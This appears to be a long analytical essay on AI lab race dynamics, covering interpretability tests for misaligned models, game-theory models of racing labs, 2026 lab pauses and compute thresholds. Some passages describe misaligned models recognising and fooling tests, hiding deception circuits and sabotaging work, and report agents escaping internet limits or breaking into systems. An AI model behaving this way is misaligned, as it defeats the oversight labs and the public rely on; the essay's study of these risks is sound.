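Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a finished model is seriously misaligned, and they have a test that flags 80% of misaligned models and 10% of sound ones. These figures are invented.

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be misaligned. The test would flag 160 of those and miss 40. It would also wrongly flag 80 of the 800 sound models and clear the other 720. The chance that a model is misaligned is therefore about 5% after a clean result (40 out of 760) and about 67% after a flag (160 out of 240).

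Neither test result is enough to decide what the lab should do, because the decision also depends on the lab's lead over its rival. Suppose deploying a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe, and the lab is sure to be first if it deploys now. It could instead spend a long time repairing the model, which would leave a 5% risk of misalignment whatever the test found, but might let the rival finish first. As in the earlier example, a safe win by the lab counts as 1, a catastrophe as 0, and a win by the hostile rival as 0.12.

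After an alarm, deploying the model is worth 0.33. Against the hostile rival, repairing it first is worth 0.95p + 0.12(1 − p), where p is the chance that the lab is still first afterwards. The lab should therefore repair the model if p is above 26%. A win by the domestic rival is worth 0.45, which is more than deploying is worth, so against that rival the lab should repair the model even if it is certain to lose the race. The table gives the best choices against the hostile rival.

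| Chance of still being first after the repair | With no test | After a clean result | After an alarm | Value without the test | Value with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Repair | Repair | Repair | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 90% | Repair | Deploy | Repair | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 67% | Deploy | Deploy | Repair | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 40% | Deploy | Deploy | Repair | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 20% | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy | 0.80 | 0.80 |

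The test is worth nothing in the top and bottom rows, because the result doesn't change what the lab does. With a perfectly safe lead, the lab might as well repair the model whatever the result. With almost no lead, it deploys even after an alarm. The test is most useful in between, where a clean result can save the lab an unnecessary delay and an alarm can stop it from deploying a dangerous model.

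A lab that would never hold back a finished model is always in the bottom row, however long its lead. It can spend heavily on interpretability and be no safer. Amodei says in his second essay on pacing that the risk of losing control depends both on how well developers can look inside a model and on whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

It is hard to tell from the public record whether any lab would act on an alarm of this kind. As far as the companies have disclosed, none of the delays described so far began with something researchers saw inside a model. Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet over fears about biological weapons, and Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay in training the next model, according to WPXI. Internal evidence may have influenced decisions the labs never announced. A lab that wants people to trust its tests could say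 in advance which results would stop a release, and let embedded evaluators check whether it kept its word.

The lab should also consider that the test may be worse than it thinks. If misaligned models had learned to recognise the test and it caught only 30% of them, a clean result would leave a 16% chance that the model was misaligned, three times what the lab believed. A lab with a safe lead could then deploy a model that it should be repairing.

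A second test helps only if it catches some misaligned models that the first misses. If two independent tests were each as good as the one in the example, clean results from both would reduce the chance of misalignment to about 1%. But if both tests missed the same models, the second clean result would add nothing, and the chance would stay at 5%. This is a reason to combine tests of behaviour with tests of internals even when neither is very good, since a model that has learned to give the right answers hasn't necessarily learned to hide what produces them.

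### Whether interpretability can be reliable enough

In April 2025, Amodei thought that interpretability was close to a breakthrough. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would be highly likely to reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses in its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, use training to fix any problems, and scan it again. He strongly expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

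He also worried that powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. He thought export controls could give democracies a one- or two-year lead, and that using part of that lead might decide whether the scan worked in time. If the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, he expected competition to make any slowdown essentially impossible. He made this case for using a lead to slow down more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in, and it originally depended much more on interpretability than it did later.

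Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards. He replied to Amodei that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests were likely to provide safeguards that reliable for superintelligence. He thinks people who favour interpretability apply a double standard, because they see that a clever model can fake its answers but overlook equally serious problems in reading its internals, such as superposition and the errors in the best tools. These problems remain even if the model isn't trying to hide anything.

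The hardest problem is proving that a model has no circuit for deception. Finding one would tell researchers something definite, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nanda asks how much of a model they would need to understand before they could rule deception out, and whether even 99.99% would be enough. The field was far from that level. A commenter on his essay wrote that he knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20% to 50% of the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain.

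Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. In the worked example, the test would have to catch about 99.6% of misaligned models for a clean result to leave only a 0.1% chance of misalignment. To be 95% confident of that catch rate, a lab would have to find more than 800 planted flaws without missing one, and real flaws might still be harder to find than planted ones.

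Nanda wants labs to keep using interpretability, but alongside cheaper methods, several of which need no access to a model's internals. Another AI can read a model's written reasoning and look for bad intentions. Researchers can edit that reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded it isn't being tested. They can also question many copies of the model separately and compare the answers, or give the model what looks like a chance to misbehave unnoticed. A reader who works on controlling untrusted AI replied that reading a model's reasoning may stop working, because future models may reason in a form that people can't read.

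Since then, the evidence has favoured Nanda's view. In December 2025 he explained that his team had given up trying to understand models completely and would work on problems where it could check whether its methods helped. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised his position as being that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead", although the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. According to Infobae, Amodei was admitting by September 2026 that people still understood only a tiny fraction of what happens inside models. Anthropic had hoped to detect most problems reliably in 2027, which was then less than four months away.

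Nanda isn't very confident in his forecast. He says he can't predict what huge numbers of AIs doing research might discover, and he thinks they could appear before superintelligence does. Chen and colleagues' results make that possibility more realistic, but they don't yet apply to the problem Nanda describes. Chen and colleagues didn't study how to find out what a model secretly knows, because they consider it one of the tasks that are hard to supervise. An AI can't easily improve a deception detector if nobody can tell which models are deceptive.

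Amodei and Nanda would both use interpretability before deployment, and both think partial progress is useful. They differ over what a lab could justify if its tools found no problem. On present evidence, that result could justify deploying a model that the lab already had good reason to trust or whose mistakes people could correct, but not giving a superintelligence control over things that people couldn't take back. A strong warning deserves a response even when the tools are imperfect, because researchers can look for the same feature in other situations and steer it to see whether the model then does something dangerous.

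### Evidence that a rival could check

A warning from a leading lab is easy to dismiss because the lab has something to gain if its competitors slow down. A foreign government has even less reason to believe it. Warning signs found inside a secret model don't help much, because nobody outside the lab can repeat the test. The reader who works on controlling untrusted AI was sceptical that evidence from a model's internals could convince others that it was deceptive.

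Steering can turn some of that evidence into behaviour that anyone can watch. If suppressing a model's awareness of tests makes it start sabotaging its work, a sceptic doesn't need to trust anyone's interpretation of its activations. But recordings can be faked, so outsiders would need to run the experiment themselves. Embedded evaluators could do this, though a Chinese official might not trust an American one.

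The most persuasive evidence would come from the rival's own models. Chen and colleagues worked mainly on open-weight models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family, and published their code and tests, so a Chinese lab can repeat the work without Anthropic's help. If Chinese researchers used an American lab's published method for detecting deception and found the same problem in their own systems, they would have a reason to be careful that didn't depend on American goodwill.

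This would also make an agreement easier, because in Grace's game a player who sees more danger needs less assurance that its rival will refrain. Convincing a rival that the danger is real could therefore help as much as greatly improving inspection.

Evidence of safety would be much harder to share, because no single example can show that a model is safe, whereas one clear example is enough to show that it is dangerous. The rival would have as much trouble ruling out danger as the lab does. A lab that announced it had found no problems might even make its rival hurry, if the rival concluded that the lab was about to deploy.

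## How rivals respond when one lab holds back

In the earlier formula, the rival carried on at its own speed or slowed only because it had less to copy. But a rival also chooses how careful to be, based partly on what it expects the careful lab to do. Slowing down is therefore worth more than the formula suggests if it leads rivals to ease off the race too, and less if it encourages them to try to take the lead.

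### Why teams in a race cut corners

Many later papers start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is enmity, and 1 − e plays the same role as v in the earlier formula.

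Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, so each thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, and neither knows how capable either team is. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. It also adds ε to its risk of disaster, but this matters only if it wins, so with n teams the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals this loss when s = µ/(en), which is 0.5 here. Both teams therefore accept a 50% chance of disaster, and each has an expected value of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety.

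The formulas for the other cases give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own system riskier. Enmity between teams adds to the danger because it makes losing worse for them. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities does too, because a team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows, which is almost none when the lead is narrow.

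These results depend on how much speed a team can gain by skimping on safety. If µ were 2 instead of 1, capability would matter more, and the two teams in the worked case would choose complete safety. When µ is large and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a less capable team that skimped on safety. The teams choose only once, all at the same time, so none can react to another's choice.

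### What a believable promise changes

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that commits itself in advance, but their model can be extended to cover one. Suppose one of the two teams in the worked case secretly adopts complete safety while the other stays at a safety level of one half. The careful team wins only if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than half a point, which happens one time in eight. The chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%, and the careful team's expected value halves, from 0.25 to 0.125.

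Now suppose the rival knows that the careful team is bound to complete safety. If the rival chooses safety s, it wins with probability 1 − s²/2, so its expected value is s(1 − s²/2), which is highest when s is about 0.82. At that level the rival wins two-thirds of races while taking far less risk than before, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%. The careful team wins the other third, which raises its expected value to 0.33, while the rival does even better, at 0.54.

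Restraint helps a lab if its rival knows about it and believes it, but hurts the lab if it is secret. For this reason alone, a careful lab should want outsiders to be able to check its promises, even if it has no doubts about itself.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies. In its model, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. If one company convincingly commits to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down as well, and the whole group can end up better off.

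In the model, each additional company shifts more of the industry's resources from safety to speed. Once there are enough companies, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for each of them, but they race anyway because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

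This is a less cynical explanation of why AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on AI. A rule that binds everyone removes some of the pressure to cut corners, so a company can want such a rule for selfish reasons and still be sincere about the danger. The result depends on speed and safety drawing on the same resources, and on rivals believing the commitment. UChicago News doesn't describe how a company could convince them.

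Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, expects a weaker response. The paper models three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capabilities research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but each counts only its own losses, and labs that arrive earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize. When the labs race, they get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way toward it.

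In Gan's model, labs hurry mostly because of the commercial contest. If Gan removes the prize but lets each lab go on ignoring the harm it does to the others, the gap in risk between racing and the common rule shrinks by more than 90% when the starting risk is 75%, and by 69% when it is 25%. Removing the prize has a smaller effect in both cases if he first makes the labs account for that harm. He set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the speed he had assumed, so the model can't show how fast labs will race, only what would have to be true for them to race that fast.

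One of his results weakens the case for labs keeping their work secret. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, though, open-source releases arrive late and leave things out. They also reach foreign rivals, which the model doesn't include.

### Whether danger makes rivals stop

Companies might also restrain one another without promising anything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

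Whether two rival firms race depends on how large the risk is. Both race if it is low, and both keep pace with safety research if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, because each firm does best by matching what it expects the other to do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two firms' profits grow by 3% a month when both race, that safety research advances half as fast as capabilities can, and that the risk of disaster is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. If both firms slow down to match safety research, they give up half of their profit growth, or 1.5% a month. Both are better off slowing down if racing carries a risk of disaster of more than 1.5% a month, which is about 16% a year.

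A large drawback of this kind of restraint is that the leader's rival may start to hold back only once the lead is gone. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader goes as far beyond the safety threshold as it thinks worthwhile, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. A firm that is behind always races until it has caught up. A careful lab could accept losing its lead to another American company, but if the rival were a hostile state, it would be giving up the protection it was racing for.

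*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. In its model, a higher risk of catastrophe makes racing rational in more circumstances, including some where the racers expect it to leave them worse off. The conclusions differ because the winner in this model takes nearly everything and the follower faces certain doom, so even a slim chance of surviving as the winner is better than coming second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can keep making money unless a disaster stops them.

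OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to the second case, since both can sell AI for years without either destroying the other. The United States and China may be closer to the first. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the two countries, but that would require each government to believe it could live with second place. Leaders make this harder when they say that whoever wins AI wins everything. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

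The models also differ on whether rivals should know how capable each other's systems are. In *Racing to the Precipice*, this knowledge increases the danger. But Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that stops holding back can gain a larger lead before its rival notices. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that a working paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also found that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners almost guaranteed victory.

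Real labs watch one another for years and can change course, so the model in which firms respond to each other is the better guide. In that model, delaying a release gives followers less to copy, but it has the drawback of leaving rivals unsure what the lab has built. The lab could reduce that uncertainty by letting outsiders report roughly how capable its unreleased AI models are, without publishing anything a follower could use.

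### Whether to let a rival catch up

A lab that slows down lets its rivals get closer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, but only for some rivals. In its model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. At each step, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

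A state that is far behind has little to gain from gambling, so it waits. A moderately hostile state also waits, because it can tolerate losing. A rival is dangerous when it badly wants to win and has a fair chance of doing so with an inferior system that it barely understands. The risk would fall if it caught up, because it could then get equally good results from a version it understood better. The leader may also deploy early against such a rival, to end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

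Slowing down could therefore make a hostile rival less reckless if that rival is close enough to gamble on catching up. But if the rival is so far behind that it has given up, letting it get closer brings it back into the race. Stafford and colleagues suggest that third countries could reduce the risk by helping the follower catch up or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the follower stops trying, though they think reducing hostility may work better than either.

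The draft also warns that a safety advance, which a lab might publish to protect everyone, can make a disaster more likely overall. In one example with fairly low enmity, neither side deploys its most powerful version if that version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, but both deploy it at every stage if the risk is below about 17%. An advance that brings the risk below this lower level can therefore lead states to use something they would have left alone. Once the technology is safe enough that they would use it anyway, any further improvement helps.

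This weakens Grace's case for a lab that drops out and gives its safety research to the winner, because the winner may respond by taking more risks. It doesn't overturn the case, since a rival that was going to deploy its most powerful system regardless would only become safer. The two most important assumptions are that a state that is behind can still win outright, and that both sides learn at a fixed rate whatever they spend. Stafford and colleagues also assume that the two sides settle on the least dangerous outcome available, so real races could go worse.

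Jensen and colleagues consider cheaper computing power as a different kind of help. In their model, each lab buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning equals its share of the labs' total performance. The crucial quantity is the safety tax, θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises.

When the safety tax is high, helping the stronger lab is safer than helping the weaker one. The stronger lab gets further ahead and can put more into safety, whereas helping the weaker lab pushes both to take fewer precautions. When the safety tax is low and any lab could cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker lab, because widening the gap would push it to skimp on precautions it would otherwise have taken. At very high safety taxes, a moderate subsidy to any lab makes a disaster more likely than no subsidy would.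 But a large enough subsidy to one lab can make the chance of a disaster arbitrarily small, because its rivals can no longer compete.

Helping the more careful lab isn't always right either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more careful lab is better when the other lab wrongly thinks safety is very easy. But when one lab is only somewhat more careful, the help often makes a disaster more likely. And if the careful lab is more careful because it fears disaster more, it may be better to help the other lab, which is quicker to sacrifice safety under pressure. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer for many combinations of values but didn't prove them. They also assume that labs want to win a fixed prize and care about safety only because a disaster would hurt them. A lab that valued safety for its own sake might behave better than their model predicts.

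Anthropic's case for chip controls depends on a large gap between the US and China. In both models, a wide gap can be safe because the follower gives up or can't compete, but a moderate gap may leave a determined rival close enough to gamble. If China is six to twelve months behind and very hostile, a policy that adds only a few months to the gap could leave it in the most dangerous position.

### Testing the race on people

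All of these models assume that players calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people do. Its results, released in July 2026, come from 338 participants who played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

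Playing Unsafe also earned more in every round, as *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) points out in a study that had language models play the same game. Its only drawback came at the end, when a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. The chance of a setback rose with how often they had played Unsafe. For someone who had played it in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

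An earlier model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) suggests that these groups should behave very differently. If reckless developers move s times as fast as careful ones, and the final prize is much larger than anything earned along the way, everyone is better off developing safely when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s. But because players copy whoever does best, recklessness still spreads unless the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, as in the experiment, recklessness spreads against the group's interest when the risk is between 33% and 78%. A risk of 60% falls inside that range, and 90% is above it.

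Before their experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people facing a 90% risk would play Unsafe less often than those facing a 60% risk, but they found no significant difference. They also predicted that people who generally avoid risk would play more safely, and the results did not support this either.

A further search for patterns in the data showed most clearly that players copied their opponents. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of playing Unsafe next by 80–90%. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to play it more later.

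The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This was barely significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, with those ahead more likely to play Unsafe again. Because the researchers looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed, the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the result.

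The experiment is weak evidence about companies. Players risked only their own winnings, while a lab that causes a catastrophe also harms its rivals and the public. Labs also have more options than the two buttons players chose between, such as releasing a model to a few customers, tightening security or asking for a law. Executives, investors and safety staff all influence a lab's decisions, and they may make one another more or less cautious.

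The tendency to copy rivals is more relevant than the rest because it doesn't depend on details of the prize. If executives react more to a rival's latest move than to the size of the danger, seeing a competitor slow down will change their behaviour more than warnings about risk will. But they would also copy a competitor that sped up, so one reckless lab could undo a careful lab's good example.

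### What the labs have done

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, OpenAI promised to reduce its enmity towards a careful winner to zero, which would remove its reason to cut corners. OpenAI has gone on competing, so it has given up nothing for the promise so far. Outsiders can't check the promise, since OpenAI itself decides which projects share its values and how close they are to AGI. No other frontier lab is known to have made the same promise.

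Anthropic's early restraint didn't slow its rivals either. It did not release the first version of Claude in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic explained its decision in *Core views* the following year, so its example came too late to influence ChatGPT's release.

Anthropic later made a more formal promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. It pledged to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

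This change makes sense if rivals don't react, as the earlier calculation assumed, because a lab with no lead gains little by waiting. But a promise that lapses when a rival gets close does much less to influence rivals. It gives them no reason to relax, and any of them can release Anthropic from it by catching up. The change spared Anthropic a pause that might have lost it the race, but it also made Anthropic's next promise harder to believe. In Anthropic's defence, a lab that would break an unconditional promise under pressure is more honest if it makes a conditional one. Either way, Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant.

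Anthropic held back its Mythos model between February and June 2026. Amodei admitted that this probably used up a significant part of the company's lead, which implies that competitors kept going. Outsiders could see that Mythos wasn't on general sale, but they had to take Anthropic's word for what the model could do, and so for how much the company was giving up. A rival that doubted Anthropic could have dismissed the delay as publicity.

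After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, another agent got round the limits on its internet access during training, and OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported.

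These pauses required more sacrifice than most promises do, but OpenAI announced them itself, and outsiders could not independently confirm what had stopped. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Each company was reacting to its own failures, so the pauses are better evidence that accidents make labs cautious than that one lab's caution spreads to another.

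GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of how rivals behave. According to Reuters, OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. OpenAI lost an upgrade but could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release on 3 September. The public could see that the new model hadn't appeared, but not the test results behind the decision. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, two days after news of OpenAI's decision broke. Google didn't wait for OpenAI, but the timing doesn't show that it was taking advantage, because it must have planned the launch well before the news broke and it restricted access to the model at first.

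Rivals have been quicker to match steps that don't slow them down. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, and Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies gave up some privacy, and the step cost Anthropic a good deal of money, but both could still move as fast as before. At least part of the commitment was also easy to check, because evaluators know whether a company has let them in and what it has kept from them.

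On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much by speeding up. Even a rule that made every lab spend a quarter of its compute on safety would reduce the risk only from 75% to 54%, while a common limit on capabilities research would reduce it to about 4%.

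Anthropic's latest measures do slow it down, but Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay will set it back by only days and the 14-day wait between models by about two weeks. Embedded evaluators could confirm both the delay and the wait. Anthropic announced the measures at the end of November 2026, so by early December it was too soon to judge whether rivals would follow.

A better test will come in January, when Anthropic is due to decide whether to extend the training delay. If it extends the delay, it will have to let its evaluators say publicly that the training run hasn't started. Otherwise, OpenAI and Google will have little reason to believe the delay is real.

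## Why it is hard to agree on a compute threshold

If Anthropic extends its training delay in January, OpenAI and Google could match it, but each lab would still have to decide for itself how strong a model it could build before stopping again, and none would want to stop earlier than its rivals. A limit that binds them equally needs a number that they all measure in the same way. When governments have chosen such a number, they have usually chosen an amount of training compute.

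### Why compute is the usual candidate

A developer can count the arithmetic operations it uses to train a model and estimate the total before training starts, but it doesn't know what the model will be able to do until the model exists. A compute limit can therefore stop a developer before it builds something dangerous, while a test can only find the danger afterwards. A large training run also requires thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, and outsiders can see much of this.

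For most language models, a simple formula gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters (the numbers the model learns) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training software does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

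An inspector who knew nothing about the model could get a similar figure from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but reaches perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 16,000 H100s would take about 69 days to train Llama 3.1. Governments that distrust each other could make this calculation without showing each other their models.

### The lines drawn so far

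| Rule | Line (FLOP) | What applies above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer must notify the European Commission and manage serious risks | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| Biden's executive order on AI | 10²⁶ | The developer had to report its training plans and safety tests | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer must report serious incidents and, if it is large, publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
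| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Nobody may train the model | A proposal only |

The three government rules use compute to decide who has to do paperwork, so a badly set threshold wastes some effort or misses a developer that should have reported. MIRI's threshold is a cap on compute itself. Setting it wrong could allow a catastrophe or stop harmless work, so governments would argue about it much harder.

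Nobody knows at what level of compute the danger begins, so there is little evidence to settle the argument over a threshold. The drafters chose round powers of ten, and the highest threshold in the table is 100 times the lowest. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A ceiling at 10²⁶ FLOP, the American figure, would therefore have allowed most of those models, although Anthropic's chief executive called that year for the whole field to slow down.

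### The line moves

A fixed threshold also weakens with time, because developers learn to do more with less compute. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Epoch AI has estimated, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, barely above the EU's threshold. With a sixfold yearly gain, it will take about 2.8 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. At the much faster rate that MIRI estimates, it will take less than 10²⁴.

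Training with less compute also requires fewer chips. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 16,000 H100s for about six months. A developer could finish a run of 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in under three months on 1,000 H100s, and many more organisations own 1,000 chips than 16,000.

A lower ceiling would remain effective for longer. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would take a little over four years for a result that now needs 10²⁶ FLOP to fit under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would take about two and a half. MIRI's draft also restricts research into more efficient methods to slow this process, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect a new idea than a new data centre.

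A regulator could lower the threshold every year. The European Commission can already amend its own, but the signatories to a treaty would have to agree on each change, and estimates of the annual gain in training efficiency range from threefold to about sixtyfold. Each reduction would also cover more universities and small companies, most of which do nothing dangerous.

### What counts as training

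Two governments that agreed on a number could still disagree about which operations to count. In 2023, the obvious choice was pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Labs have since shifted compute to reinforcement learning and other post-training. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training's share of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic was 67% in early 2024 and is projected to be 7% in late 2026, compared with 55% for post-training. If a single model's training compute were split in the same ratio, a lab that reported 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training would have used nearly nine times as much across both stages.

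Existing rules differ on this. The EU counts all the compute a developer uses before release to make a model more capable, including compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another). California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data. MIRI's draft sets a separate, lower limit for post-training.

Compute is harder to count when a model is distilled. Suppose a lab trains one model with 10²⁶ FLOP and then uses its answers to train a smaller one with 10²⁴. If the rule counts only the smaller model's training, the lab can produce a capable model while staying far below the EU's threshold. If the rule also counts the larger model's training, a company that distils Claude has to report compute that Anthropic used and may never have disclosed. American labs would presumably want to include the larger model's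 compute, and Chinese labs would not.

A lab could also stop just below a limit, give the model a new name and carry on training it. Or it could train several specialised models separately and combine them. A rule could count all the compute used to train a model and the models it was built from, but inspectors would need a reliable history of every model. The total would still leave out compute used after training, when a model can become more capable simply by having longer to think about each answer.

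### Why a blurred line weakens cooperation

The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for a solution that people settle on because it stands out, even if they can't discuss it. A round number like 10²⁶ stands out, but it loses that advantage if the threshold becomes "10²⁶, including reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, and falling by two-thirds a year". A lab that disliked one part of this longer definition would also have an easy argument for changing the rest.

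Anthropic loosely based its proposed mechanism for a joint slowdown on the agreements that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American. The 1987 treaty set a very clear limit: it banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, so possessing even one was a breach. The two sides still disagreed about measurement. Russia said one of its missiles could fly only 480 kilometres, the United States said it could fly further than the treaty allowed, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. A compute ceiling would invite more such disputes, because it would permit a great deal of training just below the limit.

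Labs would have a strong incentive to train right up to the limit. If one went 10% over and nothing bad happened, the others would find it hard to justify staying below. Eight successive increases of 10% would more than double the limit, though none would look like a decision to abandon it.

Inspectors could also wrongly accuse a lab that complies. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁶ FLOP and a lab uses 8 × 10²⁵, running its chips at 30% of their top speed. An inspector who counts the chips and the days but assumes 40% will calculate 1.07 × 10²⁶ and report a breach. If inspectors allow a margin of a third to avoid such mistakes, a lab can exceed the ceiling by a third and blame measurement error. In Grace's middle game, a player should hold back only if it is at least 80% confident that its rival will too, and errors of this size could easily push its confidence below that level.

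### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

In an experiment on climate negotiations published in 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how much it matters whether people know where danger begins. People played in groups of ten. Each player had 20 counters to keep or give to the group, ten worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. For every counter given, each player in the group received €0.05. If the group gave too few, every player lost €15. The players could announce non-binding targets and pledges beforehand.

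In one version of the experiment, groups knew they had to give 150 counters to avoid a loss, and most did. In another, the threshold could be any number from 100 to 200, and players learned the number only after they had given. Groups then gave so little that a loss was almost certain. In a further version, players were uncertain about the size of the loss, which ranged from €10 to €20, but this did not reduce giving in this way.

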